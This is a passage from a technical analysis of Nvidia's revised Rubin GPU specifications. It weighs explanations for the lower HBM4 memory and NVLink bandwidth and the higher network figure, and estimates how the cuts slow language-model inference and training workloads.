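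Nvidia also cut the bandwidth of NVLink, which doesn't use HBM. That is some evidence of a wider problem with the package or the system, though the two cuts may have separate causes.

Power is a weaker explanation. Chu and colleagues describe two standard power settings for a Rubin GPU, 1,800 watts for efficiency and 2,300 watts for maximum speed. Both are software settings on identical hardware, and users can choose other limits up to 2,300 watts. Reducing bandwidth from 22 TB/s to 19.2 TB/s saves about 22 watts for each picojoule (trillionth of a joule) needed to move one bit. HBM needs a few picojoules per bit. At four, the reduction would save about 90 watts, or 4% of the higher limit.

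That saving would be welcome, but Nvidia didn't need to lower the specification to get it. It could have kept 22 TB/s as the maximum for the 2,300-watt setting and let the memory run more slowly at 1,800 watts. It also left the full GPU's compute ratings unchanged, though the compute dies use much of the power. Heat inside the memory stacks is harder to rule out, because a stack can be too hot even when the GPU as a whole is well within its power limit.

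A shortage of fast memory stacks remains the best explanation, mainly because SemiAnalysis predicted a lower speed for that reason eight months before the change was reported, and was fairly close on the size of the reduction. Nobody made a comparable prediction based on a faulty controller. This evidence is still circumstantial. Analysts who follow the memory market will hear about problems at the memory makers sooner than about problems inside Nvidia, so the lack of reports about the controller is only weak evidence that it works as planned. PCWPlus.hu says it is unproven that any technical problem forced Nvidia to lower its targets.

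### What the eight-GPU board adds

The HGX Rubin NVL8 lost memory capacity as well as bandwidth. Both reductions are consistent with each GPU having seven memory stacks instead of eight, though Nvidia has not confirmed that number.

The NVL8 more likely has seven stacks per GPU than eight slower ones, because that single change explains both its listed bandwidth and its capacity. Eight stacks at the standard 8 Gb/s would fit the bandwidth slightly better, giving the board 131 TB/s, against 134 from seven faster stacks and the listed 130. Nvidia could then be using its fast stacks in the NVL72 and ordinary ones in the NVL8. But eight stacks per GPU would add up to 2.3 TB of memory, not the listed 2.0 TB. Nvidia could have switched to binary units, in which a terabyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes, and this may be why it lists the previous board at 2.1 TB. However, the same conversion would give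 2.1 TB for the NVL8 as well.

Nexithon Technologies calls the missing stack "a supply decision". On this view, Nvidia had enough compute dies but not enough good memory, so it saved stacks on the product where they mattered least. This would free eight stacks per NVL8 board, enough for one more full GPU in an NVL72.

The seven-stack GPUs could also be eight-stack packages in which one stack, or the connection to it, doesn't work. Nvidia joins the stacks and the compute dies permanently, so a single bad stack would otherwise spoil an expensive package. Suppose, again using an invented number, that each stack has a 97% chance of working after assembly. All eight would work in 78% of packages (0.97 to the eighth power), and exactly seven would work in another 19%. By selling the second group as a lower grade, Nvidia could use almost 98% of its packages instead of 78%. It has sold GPUs with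 an unused memory position before, such as the H100, which has room for six stacks and uses five.

The NVL8's lower training ratings fit this explanation better than a simple shortage of memory, because Nvidia might well combine a missing stack with slightly weaker compute dies in one cheaper grade. Nvidia may also be using the NVL8 both to save memory and to sell imperfect packages. Neither explanation accounts for the remaining seven stacks running at 9.4 Gb/s rather than 10.7.

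### Evidence that would settle it

Anyone with access to an NVL8 could check the number of memory stacks in a few minutes. Nvidia's software shows the width of a GPU's memory interface, which should be 14,336 bits with seven stacks and 16,384 with eight. It also shows the installed capacity, so seven stacks should be easy to tell from eight.

The most useful evidence for the cause of the lower pin speed would be the speed at which suppliers test the stacks they ship to Nvidia. If most of those stacks pass at 10.7 Gb/s and Nvidia runs them at 9.4, the limit is in the GPU, the package or the cooling. If they pass only at about 9.6, the speed TechPowerUp reported, the limit is in the memory. Suppliers rarely publish such data for a particular customer, but an analyst with good contacts might obtain it.

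An easier test would be for an owner to run a program that does little except read memory, and measure the bandwidth at power limits of 1,800 and 2,300 watts. If the bandwidth and the memory clock are the same at both limits, the overall power limit is not what holds the GPU to 19.2 TB/s.

Later versions of Rubin may also help explain the cut. If Nvidia raises the bandwidth when newer stacks arrive and leaves the compute dies unchanged, the memory was almost certainly the limit. If the increase comes only with a revised compute die or package, the limit was more likely in Nvidia's own hardware. Distinguishing a shortage of fast stacks from a deliberate choice to build more GPUs would require knowing how many fast stacks the suppliers offered and at what price, and those terms are in confidential contracts.

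## Why the NVLink figure fell and the network figure rose

Nvidia has not given a separate reason for the NVLink cut. Its October statement, as TecStudio reports it, covers memory and links together. The hardware design suggests that every link runs about a sixth slower than planned. The network figure probably rose because Nvidia now counts an extra port, which doesn't carry the main traffic between GPUs.

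### How NVLink 6 works

Each Rubin package includes a small chip, or chiplet, for NVLink. Its SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) circuits take data from many slow wires inside the GPU and send it out over a few very fast ones, and do the reverse for incoming data. Chu and colleagues count 36 links on this chiplet, each with a nominal speed of 400 Gb/s.

In the NVL72, a signal leaving the GPU crosses a circuit board and passes through a connector into the backplane, a dense set of copper cables at the back of the rack. It then passes through another connector and board to reach a switch chip. The 36 switch chips sit in nine trays of four. Each GPU has one link to every switch chip, so each chip has 72 links. Chu and colleagues give the chip's capacity as 28.8 Tb/s, which matches 72 links at 400 Gb/s each.

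The old NVLink figure follows from the number of links:

36 links × 400 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 1,800 GB/s, or 1.8 TB/s each way

Counting both directions gives 3.6 TB/s.

Blackwell's NVLink 5 had half this bandwidth over the same number of cables. Each of its wire pairs carried data only in one direction. In NVLink 6, both ends of a pair transmit at the same time, so each pair carries about 200 Gb/s each way. Each link uses two pairs, with 72 pairs per GPU and 5,184 per rack. With one-way pairs, Nvidia would have needed about ten thousand cables per rack, and according to Chu and colleagues, the roughly five thousand in Blackwell racks had already caused reliability problems.

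Two-way signalling is difficult because the voltages add up on the wire. Each receiver picks up its own side's outgoing signal on top of the incoming one, so a circuit called a hybrid subtracts a copy of the outgoing signal, which has to be very accurate. If the incoming signal has lost 99.9% of its power on the way, a copy just 3% too weak leaves an echo about as strong as the incoming signal. Chu and colleagues warn that even a slight delay in the copy can also make a link fail. They describe earlier uses of the technique between chips less than 5 millimetres apart, whereas Nvidia now uses it over at least a metre of copper.

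### Two ways to reach 3.0 TB/s

The new figure works out to 1.5 TB/s each way, or 12,000 Gb/s. Nvidia could reach it by running all 36 links at about 333 Gb/s or by using only 30 links at the full 400 Gb/s.

Slower links would point to a problem with signal quality. Each bit would last 20% longer, giving the receiver more time to read it. The signal would also arrive stronger, because copper and circuit boards absorb more of a fast signal than of a slow one. Nvidia could also have kept the speed on the wire and used one bit in six for extra error correction. That would give the same usable rate of 333 Gb/s and would also point to a problem with signal quality.

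Using 30 links would suggest instead that some links are faulty or that Nvidia keeps six in reserve. Faulty links on the chiplet are not a convincing reason. If each link had a 99% chance of working, all 36 would work on about 70% of chiplets, but at least 34 would work on more than 99%, so Nvidia would need to give up only two. The chiplet is also small and separate from the compute dies, so Nvidia can presumably test each one before assembly and throw away the bad ones fairly cheaply.

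A reserve against failures during operation makes more sense. Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 becomes the backbone of Rubin rack scale AI architecture* describes continuous health monitoring and fault isolation across the GPUs, CPUs and links, so the system has the means to work around a bad link. If a whole switch tray failed, each GPU would lose four links but still have 3.2 TB/s, enough to meet a 3.0 TB/s rating. But this doesn't show that Nvidia set the rating that way.

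The layout of the systems is evidence against 30 links per GPU. If every GPU in an NVL72 left the same six links unused, six switch chips, or a tray and a half, would be idle. It would be odd for Nvidia to keep building idle chips into every rack, but it apparently still includes all 36 switch chips. Nvidia lists 1,296 chips in the current NVL72, counting its own chips and the HBM4 chips. The 36 superchips account for 1,080 of these. The remaining 216 match 36 switch chips, 144 network adapters and 18 data processors made of two chips each. With 30 switch chips, the total would be 1,290.

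The unused links could also differ from GPU to GPU, which would reduce the bandwidth between some pairs. Two GPUs can exchange data only through a switch chip to which both have a working link. If each had lost a different six links, they would share only 24 switch chips, and the bandwidth between them would be 2.4 TB/s.

The eight-GPU board has a similar problem. According to Chu and colleagues, it has four switch chips, so each GPU can send nine of its 36 links to each chip. Thirty links wouldn't divide evenly among the four chips. Nvidia could run eight links to each of two chips and seven to each of the other two, but slowing all the links is simpler and works equally well in both systems.

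The main evidence on the other side is that 3.0 TB/s is a round number. Thirty full-speed links give exactly that, whereas slower links could have given 2.9 or 3.1. The rack total of 216 TB/s also matches 3.0 exactly, though Nvidia may have calculated it from a rounded figure. This evidence is fairly weak, because engineers often choose a convenient fraction of the original speed, such as five-sixths.

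Slower links are therefore more likely than fewer links, but an owner could quickly check with Nvidia's management software, which lists a GPU's NVLink connections and their speeds. It should show 36 links at about 42 GB/s each way if the links are slower, or 30 at 50 GB/s if there are fewer. If a healthy rack transfers clearly more than 1.5 TB/s each way, Nvidia is holding bandwidth in reserve.

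### The chip or the path between chips

In *Ostuda krále umělé inteligence?* ("A disgrace for the king of AI?"), on the Czech site Cnews.cz, Olšan argues that Nvidia cannot blame the NVLink cut on its memory suppliers, since NVLink doesn't use HBM4. Nvidia alone is responsible for the controllers and transceivers that determine NVLink's speed. Olšan concludes that the Rubin chip probably fell short of Nvidia's ambitions, or that Nvidia expected too much of the 3-nanometre process TSMC uses to make it.

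Olšan also considers cables and circuit boards as a possible limit, but gives two reasons to doubt this: poor cables would hardly justify lowering the chip's own specification, and Nvidia could use shorter connections or better parts.

The objection about the specification is not very strong. Nvidia publishes the Rubin GPU's figures on the NVL72 product page, alongside the rack's, and buyers get the GPU as part of a system. If the chiplet could manage 3.6 TB/s but the path to the switch could not, it would be honest for Nvidia to base both sets of figures on 3.0 TB/s.

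Better parts are also harder to add than Olšan suggests. Chu and colleagues write that two-way signalling makes NVLink 6 much less tolerant of signal loss, and that Nvidia had already given the switch board 32 layers and a better insulating material. The next step up would be quartz cloth, which costs several times as much as the best glass cloth and is harder to process. Shorter connections would require a different rack. Once manufacturers are building racks in volume, either change would require new parts, new tests and a delay, whereas Nvidia can probably lower the link speed by changing settings.

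Each rack has so many wires that volume production is a much harder test than a laboratory. If one pair in 10,000 were too poor for full speed, about 40% of racks would contain at least one such pair. Reducing that to 5% would require no more than about one bad pair in 100,000. These failure rates are invented, but they show how a link that works well on a few early racks can still be too fast for thousands of them. According to Olšan, Nvidia presented the original specifications at a conference in July, when by its own account Rubin was already in volume production, and lowered them about three months later. That timing fits this explanation, although Nvidia may simply have reused old figures in July.

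Power probably had little to do with the NVLink cut, which removes 43 TB/s of link traffic per rack. At 5 picojoules per bit, a plausible figure for links of this length, that saves about 1.7 kilowatts, less than 1% of the 220 kilowatts that Chu and colleagues give as the rack's upper limit. Heat concentrated in the small NVLink chiplet could still be a problem, but nobody has reported one.

The best evidence for Olšan's view comes from the eight-GPU board. Its GPUs and switch chips sit close together and don't need the cable backplane, yet its NVLink bandwidth fell by the same 16.7%. If the backplane were the only limit, Nvidia could have left the board at 28.8 TB/s. The two systems share the NVLink chiplet and the switch chip, so a limit in either would explain the equal cuts. Nvidia may instead have chosen one speed for all its Rubin products to avoid testing and supporting two. It didn't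 keep the memory specification uniform, but the board probably has less memory because of limited supply.

A limit in Nvidia's own chips seems somewhat more likely than one in the cables, but both could contribute if the design has little margin, because a weaker echo-cancelling circuit needs a cleaner cable. Either way, Nvidia bears most of the responsibility because it designs both the chips and the rack. Outside companies make some of the parts, such as Amphenol's connectors, but Nvidia decided how fast to run signals through them.

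The distinction matters mostly because it affects how Nvidia could restore the speed. Better cables or boards could restore it in later racks without a new GPU. A limit in the chiplet or the switch chip would last until Nvidia revised that chip, and racks already installed would keep the lower speed.

### Why the network figure rose

The network adapters are separate from the NVLink chiplet, so Nvidia can't have traded bandwidth from one to the other. A faster adapter is unlikely to explain the increase in network bandwidth from 0.40 to 0.45 TB/s per GPU. The ConnectX-9 adapter has a port speed of 800 Gb/s. A 12.5% increase would make that 900 Gb/s, which is not a standard speed for Ethernet or InfiniBand, and the switches at the other end could not use it.

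A better explanation involves BlueField-4, Nvidia's data processing unit, which is a network adapter with its own CPU. It handles networking, storage and security work, leaving the main processors free to run models. StorageReview's *NVIDIA launches Vera Rubin architecture at CES 2026* reports that BlueField-4 contains a ConnectX-9 and has 800 Gb/s of network bandwidth, which is 0.1 TB/s each way, or 0.2 TB/s counting both directions.

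A compute tray in Nvidia's reference design has eight ConnectX-9 adapters, two for each of its four GPUs, and one BlueField-4. The eight adapters provide 1.6 TB/s, counting both directions, or 0.40 TB/s per GPU, which is the old figure. Adding the BlueField-4 raises the total to 1.8 TB/s, or 0.45 TB/s per GPU.

The same addition works for the other systems, if each has one BlueField-4. An NVL8 has one ConnectX-9 per GPU instead of two, according to Chu and colleagues. That explains why its network figure per GPU is half the rack's. Nvidia counts both directions for both products, so the lower figure reflects a real difference in bandwidth.

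| System | GPU network ports, both directions | With one BlueField-4 per tray or server | Nvidia's new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 (18 trays) | 28.8 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 | 1.6 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| NVL4 | 0.8 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | 1 TB/s |

The NVL4 is the most useful test of the BlueField-4 explanation. Its four GPUs have only one 800 Gb/s port each, so an extra BlueField-4 adds 25%, for a total of exactly 1 TB/s. A general increase of 12.5% would give 0.9 TB/s, which Nvidia would presumably have printed as 0.9, as it does for the superchip. HardverFokusz.hu reports 1 TB/s, which matches the BlueField-4 explanation.

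Nvidia could instead have switched from quoting each port's usable speed to quoting its raw speed, which is higher because it includes error correction and other overhead. Chu and colleagues use both 200 and 224 Gb/s for current fast electrical lanes, a difference of 12%. But that increase would bring the rack to 32.3 TB/s rather than 32.4, and the NVL4 to 0.9.

The BlueField-4 explanation is still an inference. Nvidia lists the BlueField-4 as part of the NVL72 and marks the network figure as bidirectional, but does not say which ports the figure counts. Nvidia's current label, "Networking Bandwidth", could cover any network connection in the rack, including the extra port, though ServerNews describes both the old and new values as scale-out bandwidth.

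In the reference design, the BlueField-4 serves the front-end network, which connects a system to storage, users and the rest of the data centre. GPUs in different racks exchange results over a separate back-end network, through the ConnectX-9 adapters. If the inference is right, the back-end network still runs at 0.2 TB/s each way per GPU, and the higher network figure does not offset the slower NVLink. Even if all the extra bandwidth were available between GPUs, it would replace only a twelfth of what NVLink lost.

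Many buyers will not have the extra port. Chu and colleagues expect most of the largest cloud companies to replace the expensive BlueField-4 with their own module or a plain ConnectX-9. A buyer who needs to know the real network bandwidth should therefore ask the system builder how many ports each tray has, how fast they are, and which network each one serves.

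## Estimating the effect on a workload

A task limited entirely by memory bandwidth takes 14.6% longer at 19.2 TB/s than at 22 TB/s (22/19.2 = 1.146). A task limited entirely by NVLink bandwidth takes 20% longer (3.6/3.0 = 1.2), and one that waits for neither takes no longer. Real workloads fall between these cases, so to estimate the effect on a workload, a buyer needs to know how it divides its time between arithmetic, memory and links.

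### The roofline model

The roofline model compares the arithmetic a task does with the data it moves. The number of operations per byte is the task's arithmetic intensity. The hardware has a matching ratio, for which the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this formula:

critical intensity = peak compute rate ÷ memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth limits the task below the critical intensity, and compute limits it above. The model is named for the shape of its graph, in which the attainable speed rises with intensity and then levels off at the peak compute rate.

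Rubin is rated at 35 petaflops for dense NVFP4 arithmetic, in which the GPU skips no zeros. Cutting the bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s raises the critical intensity from 35,000 ÷ 22 = 1,591 operations per byte to 35,000 ÷ 19.2 = 1,823. Tasks below 1,591 lose the full 12.7% of their speed, and tasks above 1,823 lose nothing. Tasks in between change from compute-limited to bandwidth-limited and lose part of their speed. At 1,700 operations per byte, the loss is 6.7%.

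The threshold depends on the number format. Nvidia rates the GPU at 4 petaflops for 16-bit arithmetic, so the threshold for that format rises from 182 to 208. If zero-skipping worked perfectly and the GPU reached 50 petaflops in NVFP4, the threshold would be about 2,600, and more tasks would be limited by bandwidth.

For a language model, the intensity depends mostly on how many tokens are processed each time the weights are read. Applying one weight to one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A four-bit weight occupies half a byte, so each token adds four operations per byte. Rubin used to become compute-limited at about 400 tokens per reading of a weight matrix, and now does so at about 456.

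Moving the tokens' own data raises these numbers. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) includes that traffic in a calculation for Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model, on the GB200 version of Blackwell. It finds that each expert needs at least 1,418 tokens per step to stop being limited by bandwidth, but its formula counts a whole byte for every four-bit number. With half a byte, the answer is about 430 tokens for GB200, and the same method gives about 620 for Rubin at 22 TB/s and 770 at 19.2 TB/s. The paper's main point still holds, because it puts the usual number in services that need fast responses at a few hundred, which on Rubin is still mostly in the bandwidth-limited range.

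### A decode step

Suppose a GPU holds 120 GB of weights and serves 40 users, each with 2 GB of KV cache. Every decode step then reads 200 GB:

at 22 TB/s: 200 ÷ 22,000 = 9.1 milliseconds, or 110 steps per second

at 19.2 TB/s: 200 ÷ 19,200 = 10.4 milliseconds, or 96 steps per second

Each step gives every user one token, so interactivity falls from 110 to 96 tokens per second per user, and the GPU's total output falls from 4,400 to 3,840 tokens per second.

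A program that achieves 80% of the theoretical bandwidth would run 88 steps per second before the cut and 77 after, which is the same percentage loss. Fixed delays make the percentage loss smaller. If the GPU also waits 2 milliseconds in each step for instructions or for other GPUs, throughput falls by 10.7% instead of 12.7%.

Such delays can be large for small models. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) reports that CPU work took up to 30% of the time when OPT-1.3B decoded 512 sequences at once. Serving a single user calls for similar caution. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) examines this case with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four types of GPU.

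### Combining compute, memory and links

Most workloads spend some time on each resource. If the old running time is 1, the new one is

new time = compute share + memory share × 22/19.2 + link share × 3.6/3.0

The three shares are fractions of the old time and add up to 1. The compute share includes fixed delays, since the revision affects neither compute time nor those delays. With shares of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15, the new time is 0.25 + 0.6875 + 0.18 = 1.1175. The work takes 11.8% longer, and throughput falls by 10.5%.

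The formula assumes that the phases run one after another, although a GPU calculates and moves data at the same time. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that this overlap happens within a single GPU operation, and that a decode step is a long sequence of such operations. The memory share is the time spent in operations limited by memory, and the compute share is the time spent in those limited by arithmetic.

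Software can also make different phases overlap, and then the longest phase sets the total time. Memory is the longest phase in the example, so with perfect overlap the work would have taken 0.60 under the old specification and would take 0.69 under the new one. Both times are much shorter than without overlap, but the relative loss is larger, at the full 14.6%. If compute were the longest phase by a good margin, there would be no loss. Near the balance point, the loss is in between. If 10 milliseconds of arithmetic used to overlap with 9.5 milliseconds of memory traffic, that traffic now takes 10.9 milliseconds and the whole task takes 8.9% longer.

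Transfers between GPUs usually overlap partly with other work. *The qs Inequality* (2026) models this by adding to the time per token only the part of each transfer that doesn't overlap. A modest slowdown can therefore have a disproportionate effect. For example, a 10-millisecond transfer that can overlap with up to 9 milliseconds of other work adds 1 millisecond. If slower NVLink lengthens the transfer to 12 milliseconds, it adds 3 milliseconds.

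Buyers will often have measured their shares on older hardware. Those shares need converting because Rubin speeds up some resources more than others. At launch, Nvidia promised 3.5 times GB200's dense four-bit compute, 2.75 times its memory bandwidth and twice its NVLink bandwidth. If the shares in the example came from a GB200, the work would have taken 0.25/3.5 + 0.60/2.75 + 0.15/2 = 0.365 of the GB200 time, a speed-up of 2.74. With the revised bandwidth, it takes 0.411 of that time, a speed-up of 2.43. The work therefore takes 12.8% longer than planned, rather than the 11.8% estimated without conversion, because Rubin shortens the compute phase most, so memory and links take up a larger share of the time.

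### Estimates for common workloads

The table applies the formula to six cases. The shares for chat and coding agents come from measurements on the H100, Nvidia's GPU from two generations before Rubin. The shares for the mixture-of-experts layers come from measurements on Blackwell Ultra. The prefill row is an idealised case, and the training row is an illustration.

| Workload | Compute and fixed delays | Memory | NVLink | Extra time |
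|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of long prompts, model without experts | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Chat reply | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 | 14.0% |
| Coding-agent call | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 6.3% |
| Mixture-of-experts layer, 128 tokens per GPU | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 13.2% |
| Mixture-of-experts layer, 4,096 tokens per GPU | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 9.0% |
| Mixture-of-experts training, most communication hidden | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 5.4% |

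The effect on prefill depends heavily on prompt length. In *AgentPerfBench*, Lau, Cao and colleagues (2026) calculated the arithmetic intensity of serving Llama-3.1-70B in a 16-bit format. It was 2,366 operations per byte for coding agents, which read about 355 tokens for every token they write, and 51 for chat. Rubin's 16-bit threshold is now 208, so the long prompts of coding agents are well above it, and slower memory should not slow their prefill. Short chat prompts are below it unless the operator processes several together.

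Lau and colleagues also timed both kinds of request on a fully loaded system. The first token took 239 milliseconds for chat and 1,139 for a coding agent. Each later token took 19 milliseconds for chat and 28 for the agent. Typical outputs in their data are 299 tokens for chat and 32 for the agent. A chat reply therefore takes about 5.9 seconds, with decode taking up 96% of that time, and an agent call takes about 2.0 seconds, with decode taking up 43%. The table treats all of that decode time as bandwidth-limited, which makes both estimates slightly high.

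Some agents produce long chains of reasoning, so they spend more of their time in decode and their KV caches keep growing. Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that Llama-3-70B stores 327,680 bytes of cache per token, or 42 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens, compared with 140 GB for its 16-bit weights. With 32 users, the caches take up more memory than the weights once each user has about 13,000 tokens.

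Batch size matters much less beyond that point. In small batches, decode loses nearly the full 12.7% of its speed. In large batches with short texts, multiplications with the weights can avoid this loss, but attention usually can't. Attention compares each new token with the cached ones, and Singh puts it at 8 operations per byte for a model like Llama-3-70B, whatever the batch size. Measurements support this. *Mind the Memory Gap* identifies attention as the main cause of slowdown in large batches, and *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) found that agents' long contexts saturate memory bandwidth during decode.

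Some models are an exception. DeepSeek-V2 stores one compressed set of 576 numbers per token in each layer, and all 128 of its attention heads use the same set. That works out to roughly 240 operations per byte in a 16-bit format, above Rubin's threshold of 208. With suitable software, attention in such a model could be compute-limited, so a buyer should check the model's design before assuming that memory bandwidth will limit its speed on long texts.

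Mixture-of-experts models also depend on NVLink. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (Li, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) reports timings for a layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The model has 384 experts and uses six per token. With 128 tokens per GPU, a typical load for decode, the layer took 183 microseconds, of which the experts' calculations took 151. Each expert had only 16 tokens to process, so reading the weights took most of the 151 microseconds. Communication took 35 microseconds, though moving the data at full NVLink speed would take only about 12. The rest went to fixed delays, such as GPUs waiting for one another.

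At one token per GPU, moving the data takes less than a microsecond of a round trip that lasts at least 17, so the NVLink cut hardly matters. At 4,096 tokens per GPU, which is typical of prefill, communication took 539 of 1,185 microseconds, and most of that should grow as the link slows. The NVLink cut can therefore slow the prefill of a mixture-of-experts model even though the memory cut does not. The table's 9% is probably too low for Rubin, which speeds up the calculations more than the transfers. Converting the shares as above to account for this gives nearly 12%.

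In these tests, Li and colleagues spread tokens evenly over the experts. When they made some experts much more popular than others, the layer slowed by about half at 1,024 tokens per GPU, but communication's share fell only from 29% to 26%. All these figures leave out attention, so the effect on a whole model also depends on the length of the texts.

Elango and colleagues calculate that communication takes about nine times as long as computation in high-throughput serving. This ratio is a poor guide to the link share because they assume that the arithmetic runs at its theoretical peak and count only one matrix multiplication per expert, although the experts they describe have three. Counting all three reduces the ratio to about three. Li and colleagues measured a different model and found that communication took 0.8 times as long as computation, even at 4,096 tokens per GPU.

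In training, the effect of slower NVLink depends on how well the software overlaps communication with computation. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), an Nvidia technical report, says that traffic between experts can take up to 60% of training time for DeepSeek-V3 without optimisation. Better communication routines reduced this to 30–40%, and overlapping the traffic with computation reduced it to under 5% on H100 systems. At a 5% share, slower NVLink adds only 1% to training time.

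Those percentages come mostly from traffic over the scale-out network, since an exchange among 64 H100s has to leave the server. In an NVL72, the same exchange can stay on NVLink. Sending tokens to experts on 64 GPUs took 675 microseconds on GB200, compared with 4,626 on H100, so there is less communication time to overlap with computation.

The share of training time limited by memory bandwidth is harder to estimate. According to the same report, matrix multiplications take about 70% of the time for Llama-3 405B, which has no experts, but less than half for DeepSeek-V3. Much of the remaining time goes to small operations that move a lot of data but do little arithmetic. The example in the table uses a bandwidth-limited share of 30%. At 50%, the memory cut alone would add 7.3% to the training time.

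### What can soften the loss

Operators can reduce their bandwidth needs in several ways, but nearly all of them would have worked at 22 TB/s too. These methods can bring a system back to its planned speed only if the plan did not already include them.

The most direct way to reduce memory traffic is to store each weight in fewer bits. Rubin has a new format for this, which *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes in detail. Each weight becomes a 3-bit index that selects one of eight values from a lookup table, and a block of 512 weights shares one table. Including the table, the format uses 3.125 bits per weight, compared with 4.5 for NVFP4 including its scale factors. The GPU looks up the values inside its matrix units, so it doesn't need a separate step to unpack the weights.

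If the 120 GB of weights in the earlier decode example are in NVFP4, the new format shrinks them to 83 GB. Each step then reads 163 GB and takes 8.5 milliseconds, which gives 118 steps per second. That is more than the 110 originally expected, though the new format at 22 TB/s would have given 135. The format reduces weight traffic by 31%, so it can offset the whole cut in memory bandwidth only if weights make up at least 42% of what the GPU reads.

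The format also has drawbacks. After the lookup, the GPU multiplies at its FP8 rate, half the NVFP4 rate. Roofline arithmetic suggests that NVFP4 is faster when more than about 256 tokens share each weight matrix, so the lookup format suits small batches. Its effect on accuracy is uncertain. The eight values can be set to match where a block's weights cluster, which helps, but one table serves 512 weights, whereas NVFP4 adjusts its scale for every 16. Ibarra and colleagues expect accuracy to depend on how well the tables fit the weights and on whether sensitive layers keep a more precise format.

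Compressing the weights doesn't shrink the KV cache, which needs its own methods. Storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 halves its traffic. Singh finds that quality falls faster below 4 bits with simple methods, although a more careful one, KVQuant, reaches 3 bits with little loss. Another approach, discarding cached tokens that seem unimportant, works until a task needs something from the discarded text, and then performance drops abruptly. Neither approach gains much speed while the weights account for most of the traffic.

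Using fewer bits can also speed up transfers over NVLink. Li and colleagues sent the experts' results back in 8 bits instead of 16, which made that transfer 1.4 times as fast at 4,096 tokens per GPU, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. For that part of the traffic, the gain is larger than the loss from the slower link. At one token per GPU, the formats they compared for sending tokens out to the experts all took the same time, because fixed overhead takes up most of it.

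Larger batches can restore total output but reduce interactivity. In the decode example, the GPU would have to serve about 51 users at once instead of 40 to produce 4,400 tokens per second again. Each user would then get 87 tokens per second, down from the planned 110. The extra users' caches would bring memory use to 222 GB, which fits in the GPU's 288 GB, but with longer texts the memory could fill up before the batch is large enough to restore output.

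Spreading the experts over more GPUs reduces memory traffic without this penalty. When Li and colleagues went from 8 to 64 GPUs in a GB200 rack, each GPU held six experts of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash instead of 48. With 128 tokens per GPU, the time per layer fell from 182 to 103 microseconds. The gain disappears at one token per GPU, where each GPU reads about the same number of experts either way, and at very large batches, where arithmetic is the limit. Spreading the experts this widely also requires a rack-scale system, so buyers of the eight-GPU board, which has the larger cut to memory bandwidth, can't do it over NVLink.

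Moving KV cache to the CPU's memory mainly frees space in the GPU's memory. chuanli11 expected this use to benefit from Rubin's faster link between CPU and GPU, but when both GPUs on that link are busy, each can receive only about 0.45 TB/s, 1/43 of what it can read from HBM4. Reading the 80 GB of cache in the decode example would take 178 ms per step over the link, compared with 4.2 ms from the GPU's own memory.

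The CPU's memory is therefore suited to caches that are not in use, such as those of agents waiting for a tool to finish. Fetching Singh's 42 GB cache from there takes about 93 milliseconds, whereas recomputing it would take at least half a second even at Rubin's peak NVFP4 rate. However, there is less room for caches because, as *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) notes, each agent also keeps tool outputs, working data and its own software environment in the CPU's memory.

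Overlapping communication with computation works best when there is a lot of computation. The Megatron Core report describes hiding 93% of the expert communication in DeepSeek-V3 training by running the forward pass of one batch alongside the backward pass of another. That required reserving 20 of each GPU's processing units for communication, which made the matrix multiplications about 20% less efficient. On Rubin, computation that took just long enough to hide the transfers at 3.6 TB/s may be too short to hide them at 3.0 TB/s.

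In decode, there is much less computation to overlap with communication. Li and colleagues compared their own software, which runs communication and computation one after the other, with MegaMoE, which overlaps them. On eight GPUs, MegaMoE was up to 35% faster at 4,096 tokens per GPU, but it was slower at 128 or fewer because its GPUs exchange routing information before they send any data. Rubin may help with small batches. Ibarra and colleagues report that its GPUs need fewer back-and-forth messages to complete a transfer and can start one operation before the previous one has finished. Both features reduce waiting, which helps produce fast responses, but they do not reduce the number of bytes that must cross the link.

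## Checking the estimate against measured performance

Published benchmarks show that Rubin is much faster than Blackwell, but not how much the bandwidth cut reduces its performance. Measuring that would require running the same Rubin system at the old and new bandwidths, and nobody has published such a comparison.

Nvidia's October statement addressed a different worry, that the published results might come from faster hardware than customers receive. TecStudio quotes a spokesperson as saying that third-party benchmarks of AI agents used production specifications. The spokesperson said the benchmarks showed 30 times the performance per watt and 30 times the tokens per dollar of GB300 NVL72, the Blackwell Ultra rack. TecStudio concludes that no published result needs revising.

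Outside organisations designed most of these tests, but Nvidia ran most of them on Rubin itself.

| Test | Published (2026) | Who ran it on Rubin | Rubin hardware | Advertised memory bandwidth at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, DeepSeek-R1 | July | CoreWeave | Pre-production rack | 22 TB/s |
| AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro | August | Nvidia | NVL72, production stage not stated | 22 TB/s |
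| MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3 | November | Nvidia | 32 GPUs | 19.2 TB/s |
| MLPerf Training, DeepSeek-V3 | November | Nvidia | 256 to 1,024 GPUs | 19.2 TB/s |

The earliest date given for the revised specifications is September, from Nexithon Technologies, so Nvidia was still advertising 22 TB/s when the July and August results came out. If the October statement is right, the AgentX system's memory was already slower than its official specification. This is plausible because the Hot Chips slide that ServeTheHome reproduced in August implied about 20 TB/s per GPU. But outsiders can't confirm it, because Nvidia's accounts of the AgentX test don't include the memory speed.

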